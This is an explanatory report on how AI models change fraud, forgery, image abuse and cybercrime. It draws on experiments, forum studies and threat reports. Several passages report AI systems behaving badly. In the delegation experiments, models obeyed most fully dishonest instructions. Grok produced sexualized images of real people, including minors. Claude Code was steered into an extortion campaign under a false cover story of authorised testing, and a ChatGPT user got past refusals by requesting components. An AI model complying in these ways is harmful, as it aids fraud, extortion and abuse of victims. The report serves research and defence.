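The donation experiment was much larger and measured a decision about real money. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

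About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on whether people made a new donation. The lack of a lasting effect matters less to a scammer who needs a single large payment than to a charity that wants regular donors.

The same paper's experiments on political opinions help explain why the AI did so well. In those experiments, it beat ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received coaching.

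This limit would apply to a romance scammer, because no person can type 300 words in under a second. Gressel and colleagues had to keep their AI's messages to 10 to 30 words and slow them down. A scammer who does the same may lose the AI's advantage over experts, but few would-be scammers are experts. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, so even a slowed-down AI might be about twice as persuasive as the person using it.

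Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

The participants gave a small bonus to a well-known charity, and many people who would do that would never fall for a fraud that asked them to send their savings to a stranger. The results do show that models can do work that otherwise limits how many people a scammer can pursue. When conversations cost less, scammers can also profit from pursuing less wealthy people. But researchers operated the AI in all three experiments, and the results don't show how many beginners have started running scams.

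### Forging receipts, photographs and identity documents

A forgery only has to satisfy whoever checks it. Many home-made banknotes failed because a cashier could feel that the paper was wrong. But an employer reimbursing expenses may see only a photograph of a receipt, and an insurer only a photograph of a dented car. In such cases, an image model that can produce a convincing photograph does nearly all of the forger's work.

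Collecting the money is also easy. An employee who submits a fake receipt gets the money with their salary, and a customer who makes a false insurance claim receives the payment in their own name, whereas a thief with a stolen bank password has to find a money mule. The main obstacles to these frauds were probably making the false evidence and having the nerve to submit it.

| Forgery | What remains difficult | Most likely newcomers |
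|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Matching card records, travel dates and normal prices | Employees |
| Photograph of damage | Passing an inspection, or producing the damaged object | Insurance customers and online shoppers |
| Identity document | Matching official records and the holder's face, then moving the money | People already involved in fraud |
| Sexualized image of a real person | Very little, if the aim is to humiliate someone | Anyone with a photograph of the victim |

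The last column is an inference from who has the opportunity. Ordinary employees and customers already have the job or insurance policy that an outside fraudster would have to fake. Few would look for a forger on Telegram, but many have an image generator on their phone. They resemble the opportunists who printed banknotes on equipment they had bought for other reasons.

Forging an identity document is different because the image is only the first step. A bank may compare it with official records, or ask the applicant to turn their head in front of a camera. Someone who gets past those checks still has to use the account without being traced. Document forgery was already common before image models became good at it. Mai and colleagues cite figures from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, in which it accounts for 30% of false bank account applications. Some of these applicants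 presumably used their real names and altered a payslip.

Before AI, people could already cheat on expenses and insurance by exaggerating a real loss, borrowing a friend's receipt or changing the total on their own receipt. If an employee who used to edit receipts now generates them with AI, the number of AI forgeries rises while the number of cheats stays the same.

The number of forgeries that companies catch may therefore not show how much forgery is happening. For example, an insurer that receives 1,000 false claims a year might catch 200, then buy better software and catch 400. Its records would show that fraud had doubled, even though the number of false claims had stayed the same. Records can also miss a real increase in fraud, because an insurer that cannot recognise good AI forgeries will record them as honest claims.

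The source of the figures also matters, because companies that sell detection software have a commercial interest in making AI forgery look common. Their clients may also be unrepresentative, since firms that suspect a problem are more likely to buy the product. Insurers' own claims records are better evidence because they cover all customers and show each one's earlier claims. But insurers also have an interest in publicising the fraud they catch, since doing so may deter others.

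Random checks would provide the most useful evidence. If an insurer thoroughly investigated 1,000 randomly chosen claims each year, it could see whether the dishonest share was rising. It could also see how many of the people it caught had claimed honestly for years, which would be a direct sign of newcomers to fraud.

### Grok and the general public

Sexualized images of real people show more clearly what happens when everyone can use a harmful function, because much of the misuse in early 2026 was public.

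Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Interest grew suddenly on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. At the peak, people used Grok to undress someone in images thousands of times an hour, according to *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (Bloomberg, 2026).

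Other estimates vary with the definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had previously sued, found that about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualized, including 101 images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children, among the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of its sample of over 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of these people appeared to be women.

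Not all of these images were abusive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included people in swimwear in its count, and it did not check the original photographs, the requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people were altering pictures of themselves, as Musk had done. In a smaller study of the requests, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for images of real women or minors without their consent, The Guardian reported.

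People could already get such images elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest specialist forums, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users requested images and others made them. The board's targets had shifted from celebrities towards ordinary people.

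Someone with no skill could use that board, but they had to know about it and find a volunteer to do the work. Grok removed both steps and published the result where the victim and her friends might see it. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes other problems of this kind on the platform, including posts that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

The 14-fold increase happened within days, too fast for many people to have learned a new skill, although the Guardian reports that users coached each other on prompts. The ability had become free, well known and apparently acceptable. Many users made their requests in public from their own accounts, which suggests that they did not think of themselves as offenders. Teenagers who rented booters often didn't see themselves as offenders either.

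None of these figures measures how many people were involved. The 1.8 million sexualized images of women could have come from 180,000 users making 10 each, or from 18,000 making 100 each. Either group would probably include many people who had never visited a specialist forum, but the image counts alone cannot prove that.

X limited the feature to paying customers on January 8, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said it would block requests to Grok's account on X for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The drop in images after January 8 fits the evidence from booters that small obstacles put off casual users. But some users may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private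 and outside researchers could not count them.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry after the reports about Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Fraud is unlikely to spread through the public in quite this way. An abusive image does harm as soon as other people see it, and the person who requested it needs no payment from the victim. A scammer with an equally good tool would still have to win someone's trust and receive the money.

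### Does a machine make people more willing to cheat?

AI might also change how many people are willing to commit an offence, because asking a machine to do something dishonest may feel less dishonest than doing it oneself. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this idea in 13 experiments.

In the first, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

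The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to hand the job to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
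| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it is a 3, report a 3" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make people more comfortable with cheating, because someone can turn a dial towards profit without having to tell the program to lie.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would count as dishonest 86% of the time, which is close to the actual result. The written rules are better evidence of intent, because few people would write a false rule by accident. A quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported the numbers themselves.

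Most people use AI by typing to it, so a later experiment asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for an AI model. The participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating. They did not ask the AI model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human.

A similar experiment taxed participants' earnings and gave the money to the Red Cross. On average, participants told the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

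Human and AI helpers differed much more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they earned more by obeying. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message greatly reduced the models' compliance, while general reminders about honesty mostly worked less well. All four models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

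This result seems the most relevant to forgery. An employee who wanted a fake receipt but couldn't make one used to need a friend with the right skills, who might refuse or tell someone. If an AI model complies with the request, the employee can get the receipt without having those skills or asking another person.

The die game predicts some real behaviour, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. These are petty offences that ordinary people commit, so it is reasonable to apply the results cautiously to padded expenses or an exaggerated insurance claim. The results are much weaker evidence about serious fraud, because someone who would lie about a die roll may be horrified by the idea of emptying a pensioner's bank account. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, did not risk losing a job or going to prison, and took money only from the researchers'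 budget.

To get a fake receipt from an image generator, a person has to type in the restaurant, the date and the false total. That is closer to writing a rule than to turning a dial, so the most dramatic result in the experiments doesn't apply. It would apply better to an agent that handles someone's expenses from start to finish, because an employee could tell it to get back as much money as possible without asking whether it forged any receipts.

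## Do attackers as a group become more skilled or less?

An AI agent can let a beginner do far more than before, but the skill of attackers as a group also depends on who joins them. There are three separate questions: whether each person can do more, whether the average attacker is more capable, and whether the most capable attackers can do things nobody could do before. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) similarly treats a "broadened attacker base" and new kinds of attack as separate effects, and argues that a model's test scores alone cannot measure the risk from either.

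### Everyone can improve while the average falls

Suppose 1,000 people carry out cyberattacks, and their average skill is 50 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. AI adds 5 points to each of them. It also raises 4,000 would-be attackers from 5, which was too low to attempt anything, to 20, and they start attacking. All 5,000 people have improved, yet the average active attacker has fallen from 50 to 27:

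(1,000 × 55 + 4,000 × 20) ÷ 5,000 = 27

Far fewer newcomers would be enough to lower the average. In this example, 167 of them would pull it back below 50.

The average skill victims face may differ from the average among attackers, because more active attackers make more of the attempts. If each experienced attacker makes 100 attempts a year and each newcomer makes 5, the average skill behind an attempt is about 49, and a company might hardly notice the newcomers. If agents let each newcomer make 50 attempts, the average drops to about 32.

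Readers can learn little about the most able attackers from either average. Suppose the ten best of the original attackers rise from 90 to 95, and an attack takes a skill of 93. Those ten can now carry out an attack that nobody could before, while the average attacker is still at 27.

### How SaferAI estimated the effect of AI

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of specific kinds of cyberattack, using its formula of attackers, attempts, success and damage. Each model starts with an estimate of losses without AI.

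SaferAI modeled ransomware crews of about ten people who attack small companies. It started with roughly 700 "affiliates", the crews and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. It assumed that 200 of these were crews of about that size, and that 80 of those attacked small companies. About 32 of the 80 would both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and about 10 of the 32 would break in through a software flaw. If each of those 10 crews makes 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, together they cause losses of about $102 million a year. The estimate of 10 crews is very uncertain, and the plausible range is 1 to 40.

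SaferAI then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how AI would change each number. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given level. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project, gives the example of estimating how likely a certain attacker is to succeed at a certain step, against a certain target, with a model that solves Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty.

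Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine risk models, ransomware against small companies, because a single model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst.

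Human and simulated experts both judged the small-company scenario, so SaferAI could compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may therefore be least reliable when estimating how many people AI brings into crime.

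### Which attackers gained most

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, where the simulated experts predicted AI would help personalise emails and research targets. The changes showed no consistent pattern across skill levels, so the results don't support a simple rule that AI helps amateurs most.

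There is also some reason to doubt the phishing result. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that writing emails is only a small part of phishing, so help with writing them brings in few new attackers. An industry group recorded a sudden drop in phishing attacks in 2023 and attributed it to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web addresses. If that is right, free addresses mattered more than well-written emails.

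Estimated losses fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But SaferAI believes its method caused part of the fall. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. These two results are weak evidence that AI made skilled attackers worse.

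#### Dividing up the increase

SaferAI also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes, to calculate how much each of the four factors contributed. The method introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Because the factors multiply together, SaferAI used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The order then makes no difference, and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one.

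If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, but halved the damage from each successful attack, total harm would quadruple.

| Factor | Change | Logarithm (base 2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 2 | +1 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker | None | 0 | 0% |
| Chance of success | × 4 | +2 | 50% |
| Damage per success | × ½ | −1 | −25% |

The shares add up to 100% if the minus sign is ignored, which is how SaferAI presents them.

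None of the four factors was the main cause across the nine scenarios. A factor that mattered a great deal in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract police attention and require more infrastructure.

In the small-company ransomware scenario, the most likely number of crews rose modestly, from 10 to about 12 with the AI of October 2025 and to about 18 with a model that could solve the hardest tasks SaferAI used. But the simulated experts' range for yearly losses with the October 2025 models was about $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the small differences between scenarios mean little.

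#### How far to trust the numbers

SaferAI describes the results as illustrative rather than as forecasts, and they are now dated. In October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best BountyBench score SaferAI used was 12.5%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that by spring 2026 leading models were close to the maximum score on many cyber benchmarks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI found two of these models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its test suites.

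SaferAI's estimates for a model that solves the hardest tasks are therefore probably a better guide to the present. With such a model, the chance of a successful attack rose further in every scenario except state espionage, where it stayed about the same.

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that if an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will attempt it, and defenders who are losing money will spend more on security. SaferAI agreed that its models miss these effects because they treat the factors as independent. The models therefore leave out newcomers drawn in by other people's success, who would affect the average attacker's skill.

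### Getting into a ransomware group

Some of the human experts thought the hardest part of getting into ransomware was being accepted as an affiliate, which AI does little to help with. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A novice with an excellent AI agent would still have to find that money and persuade criminals to work with them.

Other experts thought newcomers, especially in countries with weak law enforcement, could work without a group by using old, freely available ransomware code. Their colleagues replied that reputation matters in extortion, because a victim is more likely to pay a gang with a known name and a website where it publishes stolen data than an unknown person who may not be able to restore the files.

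If the need for trust and deposits is the main barrier to entering ransomware, AI would mostly help people already in it. The average ransomware attacker could then become more skilled, unlike the average phisher. The experts thought AI might help the weaker groups most, because the stronger ones already know how to do the work.

However, that might not change the average attack much. According to the experts, eight sellers account for 80% of the listings that offer access to hacked companies, and attacks are probably just as concentrated among a few affiliates. Ransomware operators also tend to give well-defended targets to their better affiliates. Helping a weak crew that rarely attacks would raise the average skill of crews more than the average skill behind an attack.

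### A competition between teams with and without agents

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, compared teams with and without AI agents in a 72-hour hacking competition in November 2025. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers 120 teams with human-supervised agents and 958 teams without agents, all of which attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

IT Brief New Zealand summarised the outcome as good for experienced teams and bad for beginners. That fairly describes the teams' speed, but the lead in challenges solved was largest when weaker teams were included.

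| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, relative to teams without | Speed with agents, relative to teams without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not reported |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | About 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | About 4.1 times |

The overall speed figure is doubtful. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with agents were slightly slower on average, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower than similar teams without them. These teams often got stuck in unproductive loops. The strongest teams presumably noticed sooner when an agent was going wrong.

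The best team without agents solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with agents solved 32. No team with an agent solved three of the hardest ones.

#### Why the figures may exaggerate the benefit

The 3.2 is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, which can make the difference look larger than it is. Suppose teams with agents solve an easy challenge 40% of the time and a hard one 4% of the time, while teams without agents solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3. But across both challenges, the teams with agents solve only 2.1 times as many.

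Of the teams without agents, 54% solved no challenges, compared with about 27% of the teams with agents. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with agents had a solve rate of 27%, about 1.7 times the 16% rate of those without.

Self-selection could explain even that difference, because teams chose whether to use agents. Suppose expert teams solve 40% of challenges and other teams 10%, and agents don't change either rate. If 60% of the teams with agents are experts, compared with 20% of the rest, the teams with agents will solve 28% and the others 16%, which is almost exactly what Hack The Box found.

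Some evidence suggests that strong teams are more likely to use AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 competition had one. Of the 54 teams with an agent account, 33 finished in the top 100. Hack The Box accepts that this does not prove the agents caused those teams' high rankings.

The tiers have a similar problem, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which already includes any help from AI. A beginner whose agent performed well could rank above an expert whose agent performed badly. The tiers therefore don't show how much people of different skill levels gained from AI. The top tier may also contain only six teams (5% of 120).

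A trial that measured everyone's skill first and then randomly chose who could use agents would be much more informative. RAND did roughly this with chatbots, but not with agents.

### Does the user's own skill still matter?

An agent might guarantee a minimum standard of work, however little the user knows, or it might multiply the user's own ability. Suppose a novice has a skill of 10 and an expert 60. A minimum of 50 raises the novice to 50 and leaves the expert at 60, which narrows the gap between them from 50 to 10. A multiplier of 1.5 raises them to 15 and 90, which widens the gap to 75.

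In the competition, AI seems mainly to have raised the minimum number of challenges people could solve, and to have increased speed more for those who were already skilled, though self-selection makes both findings uncertain. That minimum has probably risen a good deal since, because RAND's agent solved every challenge in 2026 without expert prompts.

Beginners can also make up for some lack of skill by paying for more computing power. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest. An amateur with $1,000, the most that RAND's scale allows at that level, could pay for at least ten attempts with one of the cheapest models but not one with Mythos Preview.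 These estimates cover the cost of running the model whether or not the attack works, so all ten attempts might fail.

Skill still has some value, because an expert can give a cheap model hints that a beginner often can't.

### Can the most able attackers do new things?

SaferAI tested whether AI would let the same attackers go after larger, better-defended targets, with mixed results. More ransomware crews attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. Among state teams attacking infrastructure, the number targeting large sites rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites increased by less.

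This method works poorly for an attack that nobody has attempted. SaferAI's example is script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of attackers without AI is zero, so researchers cannot multiply it to estimate the number with AI.

More recent evidence suggests that the best models do extend what skilled people can do. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws in code. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced the model, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If Mythos Preview found many of those flaws, it found problems that people had missed, and a capable attacker with a similar model could have used them before anyone fixed them.

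The average attacker could become less skilled even as some attackers become more capable. A small group might use AI to find flaws that nobody else knows about, while thousands of newcomers use it to exploit known ones.

### What an attack reveals about the attacker

With AI agents in use, investigators can judge attackers' skill less reliably from their work. They have often been able to treat an intrusion that combined several techniques and adapted to the victim's network as a sign of an experienced team, and a clumsy copy of a published attack as a sign of a beginner.

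Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each carry out 10 sophisticated attacks a year, and 4,000 novices carry out none. Anyone who sees a sophisticated attack can be sure that a skilled attacker carried it out. If agents then let each novice carry out two such attacks a year, novices account for 8,000 of the 18,000 attacks, or 44%. A sophisticated attack is now only weak evidence that the attacker is skilled, even though the skilled attackers are as active as before.

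A rise in sophisticated attacks would therefore not show that attackers had become more skilled. Public records of data breaches can't answer the question either. Aldasoro and colleagues note that these records contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools involved, partly because attackers don't report their tools.

The parts of a crime that the agent didn't handle may reveal more about the attacker's skill. A novice might break into a company expertly and then demand a ransom the company could never pay, or send the proceeds to an account in their own name. But an agent that also advised on the ransom and the payment would remove some of those clues, and a skilled attacker could make beginners' mistakes on purpose.

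## Who has been found misusing these models?

An attacker's skill may be hard to judge from the attack alone. Other evidence comes from researchers who have read what criminals tell each other on forums, and from AI companies and police, who have described the people they caught. The forums show that beginners got little out of AI up to the end of 2025, but several of the people caught or traced since then benefited greatly from it.

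### What criminals told each other

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues draws on CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words related to AI and kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025.

The researchers closely read about 3,200 of these discussions: 300 chosen at random, another 300 from a range of topics, and 2,603 that an AI model picked out because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

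About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but it nearly always failed to sort them into finer categories. It labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone past an obstacle, but the labels aren't reliable enough to make this a useful measure of uplift. The model also tended to pick long discussions of coding, although other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

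The model excluded the other 97% of threads. Many of these probably had nothing to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that criminals ignored AI.

#### Who got something out of it

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices were using AI to learn hacking or to build working tools. Novices still preferred ready-made scripts, which sellers often gave away once the scripts had become less effective. Using a chatbot instead could mean spending an evening getting it to write code that the novice couldn't check.

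The people who gained most could already program. One forum user explained that a beginner can't tell which part of the code is broken, so has trouble asking the chatbot to fix it. When someone posted a tutorial on using a chatbot to hide malware from antivirus software, another member replied that if attackers worked like this, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

Even the skilled users mostly described saving time on ordinary programming, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. They then lost some of that time checking the results.

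Agents hardly came up. The researchers found no market for AI that would set up servers, run a booter or cash out stolen money. They argue that if such methods worked, people would be selling them or showing them off, because a repeatable method would bring customers and status. They accept that someone making money may prefer to keep quiet. A few people could easily do that, but it is hard to see how thousands could.

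#### Spam, bots and simple fraud

AI caught on mainly in schemes that already depended on repeating a task thousands of times for very little money each time. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran networks of social media bots, and produced e-books to sell. Schemes like these often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI was also reducing these people's income. From 2024, they complained that fewer people visited their websites because the public was asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead. Many responded by generating even more pages. This looks like the crowded trade in Herley and Florêncio's model, where people work harder for a shrinking return.

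Some romance scammers tried to use AI to talk to more victims at once, while others used it to send a few victims more convincing pictures and voice messages. Some scammers also complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance, which left scammers with fewer targets. One forum user advised a seller of sexual chats to advertise that a real woman was replying and to charge more for it.

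Others sold abusive images. In 2023, one seller offered to make a nude picture of any woman for $1, or 90 pictures for $75. Grok later made sexualized images of real people for free. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge as a rough measure of how well guardrails work, since people pay a specialist only if they can't easily get the same thing from an ordinary product.

#### Learning from other people

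Newcomers to the forums wanted to belong to a group of hackers as well as to learn, and members complained when others filled the discussions with text from chatbots. A chatbot can explain a technique to a teenager but can't give them friends or a reputation, so it is a poor substitute for a forum for people whose interest in crime is partly social. People who only want money have less reason to join a forum.

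Many members also had legitimate programming work and, from mid-2025, increasingly worried that AI would take it away. Hughes and colleagues think such layoffs may be the most important way AI affects cybercrime, because they could push skilled developers into it. Unlike the beginners most warnings are about, these developers might raise the skill of the average attacker.

### AI products sold for crime

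WormGPT was one of the best-known chatbots marketed to criminals. Until late 2024, sellers regularly launched similar products on most major forums, usually claiming they had removed a model's guardrails or retrained it on criminal material. An advert from early 2023 promised buyers they could commit crimes from home without anyone tracing them.

The press covered these "Dark AI" products far more than forum members used them. Hughes and colleagues found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. Most posts about such products asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who had tried the products reported that the tools couldn't produce usable code without a lot of guidance from an expert.

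In 2023, Lin and colleagues studied 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models and found that all of them ran on eight underlying services. The researchers used the services to write malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, and tested the emails and websites on people recruited online. The services could produce basic attack code, so they weren't simply scams. But Hughes and colleagues, who summarise the study, point out that models and guardrails have changed considerably since then.

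Interest in Dark AI declined from early 2024 as forum users turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots. Another study, of 160 forum threads, found that criminals were mostly trying to adopt mainstream products and had very little success with custom ones.

Some forum users ran businesses reselling accounts on those mainstream products. Buyers wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits, and other users asked for help getting around bans. A criminal whose account is closed by a developer may be able to buy another the same day.

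### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues contrast two ways AI could change cybercrime. They call the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a science fiction series. In it, one person could buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does most of the work now divided among separate criminal trades. People would still have to maintain the system, respond to the police, and compete with each other for hijacked computers, servers and customers.

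In the milder future, called "vibercrime", skilled criminals get a little faster, and more beginners join and sell poor-quality tools they don't understand. The main criminal businesses still work the same way. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI model in plain language without thinking much about how the code works.

The researchers saw hints of both, the first in the spammers' networks of bots and the second in the help with coding. But they concluded that even "vibercrime" might exaggerate what had happened by the end of 2025. Their message to industry, in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, was "don't panic yet". They thought the more immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

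In the first future, police and AI companies would start finding individuals who had each done the work of a whole gang. In the second, they would find more beginners committing familiar crimes, often badly.

### People the AI companies found

One case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) comes fairly close to the Stand-Alone Complex. A criminal used the company's agent, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

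The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and organised the stolen records. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

This work would normally take a team. But the criminal was probably not a beginner, because they had given the agent a file of detailed methods to follow and a cover story about authorised security testing. The same report describes several other users with very different abilities.

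| Who | What they could do before | What the model added | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist with 17 possible victims | Enough to give the agent detailed methods | Much of the hands-on work, and the ransom notes | Anthropic staff went looking for misuse |
| Ransomware seller in Britain | Apparently not enough to write or repair the product | Nearly all of the programming | Anthropic's account does not explain |
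| North Korean remote workers | Apparently little programming or professional English | Interview answers and daily work | Public reports, then information from partners |
| Suspected Chinese spies targeting Vietnam | Expert hacking | Code and advice at nearly every stage for nine months | Anthropic staff went looking for misuse |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Good knowledge of how Windows works | Much of the programming | An automated tool that analyses how people use Claude |

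The ransomware seller is a better example of a novice than the extortionist. Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The seller had offered products on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200.

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which covers the same months, found no serious malware for sale with AI built into it, and only fairly trivial products that sellers said they had written with AI's help. The study could have missed this seller, because someone who can't repair their own ransomware has little reason to tell customers. A researcher reading the forum would see an ordinary advert, while Anthropic could see the seller's conversations with its model.

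The North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, and their wages helped fund the government's weapons programmes. The government used to train them for years at specialised universities, which limited how many it could send out. The people Anthropic found apparently couldn't write basic code or a professional message on their own. One reconstructed example in the report is a question about what an emoticon means. Yet about 80% of their activity looked like that of someone who already had a job, so they were apparently satisfying employers.

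Anthropic judged these people's abilities from what they asked Claude to do. This can mislead, because a good programmer in a hurry may also ask for a whole program. Someone who repeatedly can't fix simple faults, or doesn't understand code they have supposedly written, is more likely to be unskilled.

OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts, apparently run by one Russian speaker, used to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling victims' computers. The model refused direct requests, but the user got help, mainly with building and fixing components. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. It described developing such programs as a well-known activity for that type of criminal, which makes the case look more like vibercrime.

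By September 2026, the cases had become more serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The cases include Chinese undergraduates who produced programs for exploiting software flaws, and a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users.

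Only one case of misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, and in that case people were trying to copy a model's abilities. Criminals in the other cases managed with less capable models.

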